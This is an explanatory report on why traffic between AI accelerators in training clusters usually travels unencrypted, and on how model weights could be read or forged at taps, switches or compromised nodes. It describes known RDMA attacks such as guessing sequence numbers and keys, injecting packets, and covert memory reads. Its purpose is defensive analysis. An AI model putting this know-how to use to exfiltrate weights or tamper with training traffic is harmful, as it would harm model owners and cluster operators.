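# Unencrypted network traffic between AI accelerators and the risk of stolen model weights

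## How accelerators exchange data during training

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, which are chips (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) built for the arithmetic of neural networks. No single chip could train such a model in a reasonable time, so the accelerators divide the work and exchange intermediate results over a very fast network. Most of this traffic is neither encrypted nor authenticated. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without paying to train it. Whether someone with access to a cluster's cables, switches or network cards could obtain the weights from its traffic depends first on what the accelerators send each other.

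### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with its weights. Large language models have billions of weights. At two bytes each, 100 billion weights take up about 200 gigabytes. Training usually starts with random weights and improves them in many small steps.

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, divide a training step into four phases. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of text and predicts, at every position, the next token (a word or piece of a word). The intermediate arrays that pass from layer to layer are the activations. Comparing the predictions with the real text gives a single number, the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. The backward pass then works from the output back to the input and computes the gradient: an array as large as the model, with one entry per weight, that says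 how the loss would change if that weight changed a little. A batch is often too big for an accelerator's memory, in which case the accelerator takes it in portions and adds up the gradients as it goes. Last comes the update. In its simplest form it is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

where $w$ is a weight, $g$ its entry in the gradient and $\eta$ a small number, the learning rate. The optimizers that developers use in practice also keep running statistics of past gradients, the optimizer state, and compute the change from those.

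The simplest way to use many accelerators is data parallelism, in which every accelerator holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Because each share contains different text, each accelerator computes a different gradient in the backward pass, and the copies would diverge if each applied its own. The accelerators therefore add up their gradients, divide by the number of accelerators, and all apply the same result, which keeps the copies identical. When the shares are of equal size, this result is the gradient for the whole batch, because the batch loss is the average of the losses on the shares, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

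The gradients are added using all-reduce, a collective operation in which every participant, called a rank, contributes an array and receives the sum. PyTorch's *Distributed communication package* (2017), the documentation of a widely used training framework, notes that ranks don't have to send each other updated weights, because each runs its own optimizer on the same averaged gradient. An ordinary step of plain data parallelism therefore sends gradients over the network but not weights. Among other ways of splitting a job, sharded training also sends weights, while tensor and pipeline parallelism also send activations.

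Avesani and colleagues work through an example with eight GPUs and a model of about 128 million weights, roughly the size of GPT-2. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens of a 524,288-token batch, in two portions. The eight GPUs then perform one all-reduce over a 256-megabyte gradient. Real software rarely waits until the whole gradient is ready. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how PyTorch starts sending the first parts while the backward pass is still computing the rest, splitting the exchange into a series of smaller all-reduces.

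### Ring all-reduce with four ranks

If every rank sent its whole array to every other rank, the traffic per rank would grow with the number of ranks. Ring all-reduce avoids this by arranging the ranks in a circle, cutting each array into as many pieces as there are ranks, and having each rank send only to its neighbour.

Take four ranks with four numbers each, in positions a, b, c and d:

| | a | b | c | d |
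|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Rank 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Rank 2 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Rank 3 | 1000 | 2000 | 3000 | 4000 |
| Sum | 1111 | 2222 | 3333 | 4444 |

The digits show who has contributed: 11 in position a is the sum of ranks 0 and 1, and 111 includes rank 2 as well. Rank 0 sends to rank 1, rank 1 to rank 2, rank 2 to rank 3, and rank 3 back to rank 0. All four links are busy at once in every step, and they carry these values:

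| Step | 0 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce-scatter 1 | a: 1 | b: 20 | c: 300 | d: 4000 |
| Reduce-scatter 2 | d: 4004 | a: 11 | b: 220 | c: 3300 |
| Reduce-scatter 3 | c: 3303 | d: 4044 | a: 111 | b: 2220 |
| All-gather 1 | b: 2222 | c: 3333 | d: 4444 | a: 1111 |
| All-gather 2 | a: 1111 | b: 2222 | c: 3333 | d: 4444 |
| All-gather 3 | d: 4444 | a: 1111 | b: 2222 | c: 3333 |

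In the reduce-scatter phase, a rank receives a number, adds its own number for that position, and passes the result on. For position a, rank 0 sends 1 to rank 1, which adds 10 and sends 11 to rank 2, which adds 100 and sends 111 to rank 3, which adds 1000. Rank 3 now holds the finished sum for a. In the same way, rank 0 now holds the sum for b, rank 1 for c and rank 2 for d.

In the all-gather phase, the ranks pass the finished pieces around the ring without adding anything to them. Each rank stores the piece it receives and forwards it, and after three more steps every rank has 1111, 2222, 3333 and 4444.

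The table also shows what can be read from a single link. Each link first carries one rank's own contribution, then partial sums, then finished sums. The link from rank 0 to rank 1 carries three of the four finished sums. It doesn't carry the finished c, because rank 1 computes that itself, but it does carry 3303, which lacks only rank 1's own 30. With $N$ ranks, one link carries a fraction $(N-1)/N$ of the finished sums, or 99.9 per cent with a thousand ranks.

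The amount of traffic follows from the same table. Let $M$ be the size of the array in bytes. A piece is $M/N$ bytes, each phase has $N-1$ steps, and in each step a rank sends one piece. So each rank sends

$$2 \times (N-1) \times \frac{M}{N} = \frac{2(N-1)}{N}\, M$$

With four ranks, that is 1.5 times the array, or the six numbers in one column of the table. For the eight GPUs and 256 megabytes above, it is 448 megabytes per GPU, compared with 1,792 if every GPU sent its array to all the others. At 400 gigabits per second, sending 448 megabytes takes about 9 milliseconds. Adding ranks increases the number of steps, but the factor always stays below 2, so an all-reduce among a thousand ranks loads each link only slightly more than one among eight.

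Each step in an all-reduce has a fixed start-up delay, so for small arrays the number of steps matters more than the number of bytes. Tree all-reduce arranges the ranks as a tree, adds the arrays on the way up to the root, and distributes the sum on the way down. This takes about $2\log_2 N$ steps for $N$ ranks, compared with $2(N-1)$ for a ring. In-network reduction does the addition in the switches, so each rank sends its array once and receives the sum, but the switches must be able to read the numbers.

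### From the accelerator to the cable

Model developers seldom program these exchanges themselves. They call a library, usually NCCL (the NVIDIA Collective Communications Library) on NVIDIA hardware, which PyTorch recommends for NVIDIA's GPUs. NCCL chooses between ring, tree and other methods, cuts up the arrays and schedules the transfers. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces its workings in the source code of version 2.19.1. The paper describes ring all-reduce as in the table above, with receiving, adding and sending a piece fused into one operation. NCCL also splits each array over several parallel channels, each with its own region of the data, and different channels can leave a server through different network cards. Someone watching a single cable may therefore see only part of what the table shows for a link.

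Accelerators inside one server or rack exchange data over the scale-up network, which uses very fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. To reach servers farther away, they use the scale-out network. *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) gives scale-up networks a range of up to 10 metres and a target latency below a microsecond. Ultra Ethernet itself is designed for scale-out networks with links of 10 to 150 metres at 400 gigabits per second or more. Engineers keep the most frequent exchanges on the scale-up network and send rarer ones, often including gradient all-reduce, over the scale-out network. Many clusters also have a separate frontend network for loading training data, storing checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and administration.

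In a common layout of the scale-out network, each server has eight accelerators and eight network cards. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Training Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the Internet's standards body, describes a version in which each card in a server connects to a different switch. A second layer of switches connects those switches to one another, and clusters of many thousands of accelerators add a third layer. Ports run at 400 or 800 gigabits per second.

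An ordinary network connection would struggle at that speed because the operating system handles every packet and copies the data between memory areas, which uses processor time. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) bypasses the operating system. A program first registers a region of memory with the network card, which can then read and write that region on its own. The program also sets up a queue pair, the RDMA counterpart of a connection, with one queue for sending and one for receiving. *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) describes how the two sides first exchange queue pair numbers, starting sequence numbers, memory addresses and access keys over an ordinary TCP connection. After that, a transfer needs only a short work request in the sending queue. The card fetches the data from memory and sends it to the card at the far end, which writes it directly into the other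 machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. A card can cache only a few thousand queue pairs and slows down when it has to fetch others from the server's memory, according to *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026).

A suitable network card can access the GPU's own memory directly, a feature NVIDIA markets as GPUDirect RDMA. NCCL uses it when the card and the GPU are on the same switch inside the server, and otherwise routes data through main memory. Hu and colleagues describe how two ranks exchange data. The receiver sends a very small clear-to-send message containing the address of a free buffer and the key that permits writing to it. The sender's card then writes the data into that buffer and sends a notice that the transfer is complete.

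Two kinds of scale-out network carry RDMA in AI clusters. InfiniBand is a complete network technology with its own cards, cables and switches. RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) puts InfiniBand's messages into ordinary Ethernet packets. *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part III* (2026) reports that Meta built two 24,000-GPU clusters for its Llama 3 models, one with RoCE and one with InfiniBand. IBM's Vela cluster combines RoCE with GPUDirect, according to *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024).

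### Inside one RoCE packet

A RoCE packet that writes to remote memory has the following parts, in this order:

| Part | What it contains | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet header | Hardware addresses of sender and receiver on the current link | Gets the packet to the next device |
| IP header | Network addresses of the two endpoints | Lets routers carry the packet across the data centre |
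| UDP header | Destination port 4791, and a source port | The destination port marks the contents as RDMA; switches use the source port to choose among equally good paths |
| Base transport header | Operation code, queue pair number at the destination, packet sequence number | Selects the action and the connection, and exposes missing or duplicate packets |
| RDMA header | Memory address, access key, length | Fixes where the data goes and shows that the sender may write there |
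| Payload | Part of a gradient or other array | The data itself |
| Invariant checksum | Four bytes computed over the fields that stay the same along the way | Detects accidental damage between the endpoints |
| Ethernet checksum | Four bytes computed over the whole frame | Detects accidental damage on the current link |

The 12-byte base transport header comes from InfiniBand, whose transport protocol RoCE adopted largely unchanged, according to Hoefler and colleagues. The file *rte_ib.h* in DPDK, an open-source networking toolkit, defines the header's queue pair number and sequence number as 24 bits each. A long write takes many packets. In InfiniBand's format, only the first carries the memory address and access key, and the receiving card uses the sequence numbers to place the rest. The access key (the "rkey" in the specifications) works rather like a password for one region of memory,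 but it travels in the packet, where anyone can read it.

Together, these headers add only a few per cent to the traffic in the large transfers of a training run. Nearly all of the traffic is payload, sent in the same number format the accelerator used to compute it.

### What encryption would add

The two checksums detect errors caused by faulty cables and failing electronics. They do not protect against deliberate changes to a packet, because calculating them requires no secret, so anyone who changes the payload can compute a new checksum to match. Protection against deliberate tampering has four parts and requires a key that the attacker does not have.

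Confidentiality means someone without the key cannot learn a packet's contents, though they can still see its size, the time it passes and, usually, the two endpoints. Integrity means the receiver detects any change to the packet. Authentication means the receiver can tell that the packet comes from a holder of the key. This identifies the sender when only two machines share the key, but if a thousand share it, the receiver can tell only that one of them sent the packet. Replay protection means the receiver rejects a genuine packet when it arrives a second time. Without it, someone could record an encrypted piece of an old gradient and inject it again later, even without being able to read it.

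The standard way to get the first three is a cipher called AES-GCM. It takes a secret key (usually 128 or 256 bits) that both sides hold, and a nonce, a number that the sender uses only once with that key and that need not be secret. From the key and the nonce, AES produces a stream of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The sender combines this stream with the data, bit by bit, using the exclusive-or operation:

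$$C_i = P_i \oplus \text{AES}_K(\text{nonce}, i)$$

Here $P_i$ is the $i$-th 16-byte block of data, $K$ is the key, and $C_i$ is the resulting ciphertext block. The receiver produces the same stream and applies the same operation to restore the data. The ciphertext is the same length as the data. No block depends on any other, so hardware can process many at once.

A second calculation over the ciphertext produces the tag, which is normally 16 bytes long. This calculation can also cover header fields that must stay readable in transit, such as IP addresses. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the two differ. Without the key, an attacker has almost no chance of forging a valid tag. Lee and colleagues point out that each step of the tag calculation needs the result of the previous one, so it suits a GPU's parallel hardware less well than encryption does.

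The rule about the nonce is strict. If a sender uses the same nonce twice with one key, both packets get the same stream, and combining the two ciphertexts cancels it out:

$$C_i \oplus C'_i = P_i \oplus P'_i$$

If AES-GCM uses the same nonce twice with one key, an eavesdropper can obtain the exclusive-or of the two packets' unencrypted data, which can be enough to work out both. Reusing a nonce also makes it possible to forge authentication tags. Protocols therefore usually derive the nonce from a packet counter. The counter also helps prevent replay attacks, which AES-GCM does not stop by itself because a recorded packet still has a valid tag. The receiver keeps a record of the counter values it has accepted and drops any packet that repeats one.

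A rank cannot add its own numbers to a ciphertext, so in the reduce-scatter phase it must decrypt every piece it receives and encrypt the new partial sum. The confidential-computing systems that Lee and colleagues studied give each pair of GPUs its own key, so in the all-gather phase a rank that forwards a finished sum must also decrypt it and encrypt it again, even though the numbers don't change. With four ranks, each rank encrypts six pieces and decrypts six in every all-reduce.

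## Why this traffic usually travels unencrypted and unauthenticated

Most training software does not encrypt the gradients and weights it sends between accelerators, although a cipher such as AES-GCM could protect them. The software's developers expect the cluster's operator to keep outsiders off the network. RDMA also makes encryption harder, because its data bypasses the usual encryption software.

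The practice comes partly from scientific supercomputers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes their strong influence on the architecture of AI data centres. Speed is the priority on supercomputers, and NIST (2026) calls high performance a fundamental requirement in its security guidance for them. The intermediate numbers of a climate simulation are worth little to a thief, so few people had reason to slow the network down by encrypting them, but AI training sends more valuable numbers over much the same kind of network.

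### Software that leaves security to the network

According to the *Security Policy* included with PyTorch 2.6.0, the distributed features are for internal communication only and unsuitable for untrusted networks. They have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted, both "for performance reasons". The policy names three components: c10d, through which a training script calls all-reduce and the other collective operations; RPC, which lets one machine run functions on another; and TCPStore, a small shared table that the ranks use to find each other when a job starts.

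Performance explains the missing encryption better than the missing authorization. Encryption adds work for every byte sent, but checking a rank's credentials once, when it connects, would take a fraction of a second in a job that runs for weeks. Without that check, the components accept connections from anywhere and execute whatever work they receive, so, according to the policy, anybody with access to the network can run arbitrary code with the privileges of the user who started PyTorch. This is a much more direct way to steal the weights than capturing packets, since code running on a training machine may be able to copy the weights from memory or from a checkpoint.

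PyTorch doesn't class any of this as a vulnerability. Tenable's public catalogue entry for one such flaw, *CVE-2024-48063*, notes that several parties dispute it because PyTorch's distributed computing is intended to allow remote execution.

Other developers build on PyTorch and pass the same condition on to their users. vLLM, a widely used program for running trained language models, sends data between servers when a model is too large for one server. This traffic includes activations and the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for the text the model has processed so far. According to vLLM's *Security* guide for version 0.10.2, all communication between servers is insecure by default, and operators must protect it by placing the servers on an isolated network. The guide describes PyTorch's behaviour as known and intentional. Red Hat ships vLLM in its products, and its bulletin *RHSB-2025-001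 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) states that isolation is the only protection available for this traffic.

The practice extends beyond neural networks. XGBoost, a library for models made of decision trees, runs its own all-reduce and all-gather operations over ordinary TCP connections. XGBoost's *Security disclosure* states that these have no authentication and advises users to train on a secured network.

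### How NCCL sets up its connections

Most gradients on NVIDIA hardware travel through NCCL, so its connection set-up matters more than that of the software above it. One process creates an identifier, the program distributes it to the others, and each process, or rank, presents it to join the group, which NCCL calls a communicator. A large job can use several identifiers to spread the load, but every rank must then supply the same ones in the same order, according to *Creating a Communicator*, in the manual for AMD's counterpart to NCCL. PyTorch distributes the identifier through TCPStore, the shared table that has no authorization.

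The ranks then connect to each other and exchange the addresses they need for the real transfers. AMD's *Environment Variables* describes a check at this point, in which the two sides compare a 64-bit number called the "magic" that is different for each communicator. The check catches accidental connections, such as those from another job or a program scanning for open ports. It offers little protection against an eavesdropper, because the number crosses the network unencrypted.

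NVIDIA's *Environment Variables* lists the settings an administrator can use to adjust NCCL's connections. They cover the network interface, retries, timeouts, the RoCE version and the priority of control messages. None of them turns on encryption. But NCCL accepts external plug-ins in place of its two built-in transports (RDMA and TCP), so a cloud provider could add protection in a plug-in without changing NCCL.

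The set-up messages that start a job may use a different network from the gradients. They go through an ordinary IP interface by default, although since version 2.23 an administrator can send them over the fast RDMA network instead. An operator who isolates only the scale-out network may therefore leave these messages on a network that many more machines can reach.

Gloo, another library of collective operations that PyTorch supports, can encrypt its TCP traffic with TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. PyTorch's *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp*, which selects Gloo's transport, includes the TLS version only if whoever compiled the software enabled it. Gloo also doesn't handle most of the traffic at issue, because it sends arrays that are in a server's main memory, while NCCL sends those in GPU memory, according to PyTorch's table of supported functions.

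NVIDIA's Dynamo, a system for serving models from many machines, comes closer to a built-in solution. According to NVIDIA's *TLS* guide, operators can encrypt the requests that Dynamo's frontend sends to the machines running the model, and the answers that come back. Both travel in plaintext unless operators configure TLS. They are small compared with the arrays that GPUs exchange, and they travel over TCP, which is easy to secure with TLS.

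### Why TLS and the kernel can't encrypt RDMA traffic

A program that uses TLS normally passes its data to a library, which encrypts it and gives the ciphertext to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel divides the ciphertext into packets and passes them to the network card. Linux can also do the TLS encryption in the kernel (kTLS) or encrypt whole IP packets there with IPsec. In all three cases, software on the server's processor handles the data before the network card does.

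With RDMA, the network card itself fetches the data from memory and builds the IP packets. Inavolu and Hasan point out that TLS, kTLS and the kernel's IPsec have no access to this path. Even if an administrator set up kernel IPsec on every server in a cluster, gradients sent over RDMA would still leave unencrypted.

Having the program encrypt its data before the card sends it works badly, as Taranov (2021) explains in *sRDMA*, a talk on adding security to RDMA. In an RDMA write, the receiving card puts the data into memory without involving the processor, so no software there can check an authentication tag before the data is written, and nothing stops an attacker from resending an old packet. RDMA also has ordinary send-and-receive messages, for which the receiver provides buffers in advance. The receiving processor can check each of these messages, but the card can't discard forgeries,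 so they use up the connection's buffers. Checking every message also takes processor work that RDMA was used to avoid.

The volume of data also makes encryption difficult. A server with eight 400-gigabit ports can send 400 gigabytes per second while receiving the same amount. If one processor core could encrypt or decrypt 10 gigabytes per second, handling all of this traffic would take 80 cores. Data from a GPU would also have to pass through main memory, which GPUDirect is designed to avoid. The GPUs could do the encryption instead, as in the systems that Lee and colleagues measured, but it would then compete with training for the same chips.

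The network card can still encrypt a packet after building it. Taranov quotes a 2005 document from the internet's standards body that required RDMA protocols to permit integration with IPsec and TLS. By August 2020, NVIDIA's subsidiary Mellanox was offering a card that could apply IPsec to RoCE. PyTorch's performance argument is therefore strong against encryption in software but much weaker in a cluster whose cards have circuits for encryption.

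Inside the server, NVIDIA's Hopper generation of GPUs has a confidential-computing mode that covers eight GPUs and the four switches between them, but NVIDIA left the NVLink connections unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. For the next generation, Blackwell, NVIDIA built NVLink encryption into the hardware, and it lists the feature for up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 systems. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption*, this encryption runs at or near the speed of the links.

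### Why InfiniBand's keys don't protect the data

InfiniBand has several kinds of keys, which RoCE inherited, but they don't encrypt anything. They are numbers that a packet carries so the receiving card can decide whether to accept it.

| Key | Size | Which packets carry it | What the receiving card checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition key | 16 bits | All packets with a base transport header | Whether the sender's group of machines may talk to this one |
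| Queue key | 32 bits | Messages sent without a connection | Whether the message may enter this queue |
| Memory key (rkey) | 32 bits | Requests to read or write remote memory | Whether the request may use this region of memory |

InfiniBand's keys travel unencrypted in the packets, unlike cryptographic keys, which stay secret, and the same value remains valid from one packet to the next. The keys help direct packets to the right destination, but anyone who has read one packet can use its keys to forge another.

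The memory key is the main access control, since a card rejects writes to a memory region without the right key. But Taranov notes that any endpoint with the key can use it. InfiniBand's type 2 memory windows partly address this by tying access to a single queue pair. An attacker who can forge packets can also copy the queue pair number, so these windows mainly limit what legitimate machines can do to each other.

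Anyone can recalculate the checksum, so it can't show that a packet is genuine. Taranov cites a 2005 proposal by Manhee Lee and colleagues to replace it with a message authentication code. The code would also be 32 bits long but would depend on a secret key, so a card could reject a forged packet without changing the packet's size.

AES-GCM would also need a nonce that never repeats, and the existing headers don't have one. The packet sequence number is too short because its 24 bits allow only about 16.8 million values. Taranov calculates that a card sending 200 million packets per second would use all of them in about 80 milliseconds. A secure version therefore needs a longer counter and, in most designs, an authentication tag, so an operator can't turn on encryption without changing the packet format.

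These weaknesses can be exploited in practice. In a 2021 study that Taranov summarizes, Rothenberger and colleagues found ten vulnerabilities in InfiniBand's security mechanisms and implemented six attacks.

### Isolation in place of encryption

Because the packets themselves are unprotected, operators rely on controlling who can reach the network. Many clusters have a separate back-end network for traffic between accelerators, with no route to the internet or to the company's offices. Switches can also separate groups of machines within this network. On Ethernet, they do this with virtual LANs (VLANs), marking each frame with a group number and delivering it only to ports in that group. InfiniBand uses the partition key for the same purpose. Operators also secure the building with locks, guards and cameras.

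There is a reasonable case for leaving this traffic unencrypted. An attacker who controls a training server can read the weights or gradients in its memory whether or not the traffic is encrypted. If attackers are most likely to take over a server, money may be better spent on securing the servers than on encrypting the traffic between them.

The case for leaving traffic unencrypted is weaker when the data passes through equipment that doesn't normally contain the model, such as a switch, a cable or another customer's server. Without encryption, someone who controls a switch or taps a cable can read data that would otherwise be readable only on the training servers. Partitions and VLANs don't prevent this, because the switch that enforces them can read every packet it forwards.

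Guo and Tomlinson think firewalls and similar barriers are often inadequate against insiders, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. They also point to firmware, the built-in software of components such as network cards, which runs below the operating system, where many security tools can't reach it. Malicious code in firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. They propose "zero trust" instead, in which every user, device and application must keep proving its identity and its right to access, even inside the network. PyTorch's distributed features accept connections from anywhere, a design that assumes the network can be trusted.

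Isolation can also fail through a simple configuration problem, as it did in vLLM. Its PyNcclPipe component moves the KV cache between servers. Operators could give it a private network address, and its developers intended the service to be reachable only there. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, PyTorch's TCPStore ignored that address and listened on every network interface of the machine. Anyone who could reach any of those interfaces could send the service malicious data and take control of the server, even though the operator had followed the instructions and believed the service was private.

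Red Hat rated this flaw moderate and noted that its own products confine vLLM to an isolated network by default. Another flaw, which OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* rates 8.0 out of 10 for severity, affected servers that jointly ran one model using an older version of vLLM's engine. vLLM's developers had already turned the old engine off by default and considered a fix too invasive, so they instead recommended a secure network to anyone still using it.

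### Shared clouds

A company that owns its cluster can at least decide who has access to it. In a public cloud, unrelated customers share buildings and often switches, and the provider's configuration keeps them apart. Guo and Tomlinson list data leaks between customers among the risks. They add that attackers could exploit the software that creates virtual networks, or the interfaces that manage jobs, to intercept training data or manipulate weights.

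They describe the result as a three-way "trust dilemma". Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to guard its data centre against malicious code from either. Isolation resolves this in favour of the operator, whom users and model owners must trust to configure the network correctly and not to look at the traffic. With encryption between endpoints, customers would no longer have to trust the network, but they would still have to trust the servers unless confidential computing protects those too.

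In SageMaker, Amazon Web Services' (AWS) managed service for training models, jobs run by default in a virtual private cloud, a part of AWS's network kept separate from those of other customers, but customers have to turn on encryption between a job's machines. According to AWS's *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*, they must first allow traffic on UDP port 500, which machines use to agree on keys, and ESP, the packet format of IPsec. So SageMaker's option encrypts IP packets between the machines and doesn't depend on PyTorch or another framework.

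AWS says that distributed training usually transmits information about the model, such as its weights, and not the training dataset. It still recommends encryption as best practice for healthcare customers, and presents it to others as a way to meet regulatory requirements.

How much encryption slows training depends on how much the machines communicate. AWS warns that it can lengthen training, especially for distributed deep learning, and so make it cost more. Jobs on a single machine aren't affected, and typically neither are most of SageMaker's built-in algorithms, including XGBoost and a simple linear model. AWS gives no percentages, but the pattern follows from how all-reduce works, because a linear model may have only a few thousand weights to synchronize, while a language model has billions. Customers with the most valuable weights are therefore likely to face the largest slowdowns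 and added costs, which gives them the strongest incentive to leave encryption off.

### Clusters in several buildings

Physical security protects a cable only while it stays inside the building. Some training jobs now need more power or cooling than a single site can provide, so companies spread them over several data centres. Guo and Tomlinson warn that this exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept traffic or alter it in transit.

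Some of this traffic is more exposed than the rest. Microsoft connects data centres in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train a model together in close to real time. Dedicated fibre keeps other companies' traffic off the line, but it doesn't physically protect the whole length of the cable, so an attacker could tap a remote stretch without entering either data centre.

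These long links are also the easiest part of the network to encrypt. There are far fewer of them than cables inside a large cluster, so an operator can install encryption equipment at both ends of each link. The added delay also matters less on a route where light already takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. But this equipment doesn't encrypt traffic inside each building, so someone who compromises a switch there can still read the packets.

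### How far isolation can go

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the research organization RAND, proposes the strictest published design of this kind. It describes special facilities for running finished models, built to withstand the most capable state attackers. Each facility is divided into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. The parts communicate through protocols that engineers have mathematically proved correct. Components have as few functions as possible, which leaves an attacker less to exploit.

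This kind of isolation makes theft harder even if someone inside can read the network traffic, because they still have to get the data out. Guo and Tomlinson mention a related measure for high-security data centres: limiting how fast data can leave. At one megabit per second, copying out a 200-gigabyte model would take more than 18 days, even if the attacker used the whole connection and nobody noticed.

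RAND considers the facilities buildable today with proven technology, but unsuitable for general use because of their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Training would fit these constraints poorly because researchers change their code often, start and stop experiments, and need to see the results. A training cluster also needs large amounts of new data, and technicians have to replace failed parts, sometimes every day in the largest clusters.

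RAND assigns its design to Security Level 5, the highest level on a scale for protecting AI systems. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes that level in more detail and requires encryption as well as isolation. The weights must be kept in closely guarded enclaves, and the accelerators inside those enclaves must cryptographically protect all data on the links between chips, including NVLink. Commercial accelerators don't yet meet all of the standard's requirements.

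## Who could read the traffic, and who could forge it

An attacker can read unencrypted traffic only at a place it passes through, but may be able to forge traffic from elsewhere on the network by sending a packet that the receiving network card accepts. *Confidentiality in the Face of Pervasive Surveillance* (Barnes et al., 2015), a threat model for the internet, calls an attack passive if it accesses traffic without modifying it, and active if it modifies the traffic. These definitions don't depend on effort, so someone who breaks into a switch and makes it copy packets to another machine is still carrying out a passive attack if the original packets arrive unchanged.

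### Five positions for an attacker

An attacker's options depend mostly on their position, and the table compares five. "Node" means any machine on the network, and "encryption" means end-to-end encryption with keys that the switches don't have.

| Position | What the attacker can read passively | What the attacker can alter | Would encryption stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on a cable | All packets on that cable | Nothing with a simple tap; any packet on the cable with a device inserted into it | Yes for reading and forging, but not for cutting or delaying traffic |
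| Compromised switch | All packets passing through the switch | Any of those packets, including by dropping or delaying them | Yes for reading and forging, but not for dropping or delaying |
| Compromised node inside the job | Everything the node sends, receives or holds in memory | Its own contribution to every sum | No, because the node holds the keys |
| Compromised node outside the job | Almost none of the job's traffic | Other nodes' connections, if it can forge packets | Usually for forging, but not for overloading the network |
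| The machines' operator | Everything on the servers and switches | Everything on the servers and switches | No, unless the hardware also keeps the operator out |

A simple tap on an optical fibre diverts part of the light to a second receiver. The tap yields less when NCCL divides an array among several network cards. To change packets, the attacker has to cut the cable and insert a device that receives each packet and sends it on at 400 or 800 gigabits per second. Cutting the cable interrupts the link, and a network monitor may record the interruption.

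An attacker who compromises a switch gains access to the traffic on many cables. In a cluster where each of a server's eight cards connects to a different switch, each switch handles traffic from one card in every server attached to it. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who designed the encryption protocol sRDMA, warn that an eavesdropper on an RDMA network can easily obtain sensitive information and modify passing packets. If those packets update memory that contains program code, the attacker can insert malicious code. Gradient buffers contain numbers, so altering gradients in transit would normally corrupt the training but not let the attacker take over the server.

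Encryption protects against a compromised switch only if the switch doesn't decrypt the traffic. MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet frames, works on one link at a time, and each switch decrypts the frames before sending them on. So it stops someone tapping a link but not someone who controls a switch. In-network reduction has the same weakness, because the switches must read the numbers to add them.

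A node inside the job must hold the keys to take part, so encryption in transit doesn't keep data from it. Its network card or accelerator decrypts every array it receives, and in plain data parallelism that includes the complete gradient sum. How much of the model a single node receives depends on how the developers split the job. The node can also send false gradients with valid authentication tags. If the whole job shares one key, the node can impersonate other nodes too.

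The operator has administrative access to the servers and switches, and usually sets up the encryption. When an operator uses IPsec to protect RoCE, users of the servers never learn the keys, so they can't read each other's traffic, but the operator can still read all of it. Keeping data from the operator requires confidential computing, in which processors isolate a workload so that even an administrator can't read its memory. Companies that train on their own clusters have no outside operator to guard against, but they may still want protection from employees with administrative access.

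### What a node outside the job can do

A switch forwards a packet only through the port that leads to its destination, apart from broadcasts and the occasional packet whose destination it doesn't yet know. A compromised server outside a training job therefore doesn't receive the job's gradients, even if they are unencrypted. To read them, an attacker has to subvert the network, for example by taking over a switch or changing its routes, or break into one of the job's servers.

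Forging packets may be easier than reading them. In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) tested the security mechanisms of InfiniBand and RoCE against four kinds of attacker. The first is an ordinary user on another machine who can run RDMA programs but can't build packets by hand. The second has administrative rights on their own machine and can send any packet. The third controls the network between the victims. The fourth has planted malware on a machine that uses RDMA and wants to get data out.

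When a RoCE packet arrives, the receiving card checks that the connection exists, that the packet comes from the right network address and that its sequence number is the expected one. For a read or write, it also checks the memory key and address. An attacker who can't see the traffic has to guess these values, and ReDMArk found that many of them are easy to guess. According to the summary of its findings in *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022), cards numbered their connections in order and generated memory keys in predictable steps or with little randomness. Many open-source programs also started their sequence numbers from a fixed value.

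The sequence number is also short enough for an attacker to try every value. Rothenberger and colleagues found that this took 10 seconds with Mellanox cards and 23 seconds with Broadcom cards. They used such weaknesses to inject packets into other machines' connections and gain unauthorized access to memory. They also caused several kinds of disruption, such as forcing a connection into an unrecoverable error state.

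The sixth attack helps a thief who has already compromised a machine. Malware on the machine lets a remote computer read its memory through RDMA without involving the processor, so the server's ordinary logs don't record the transfer. On a training server, an attacker could use this to copy the weights from memory to another machine on the network, but would still have to get them out of the data centre.

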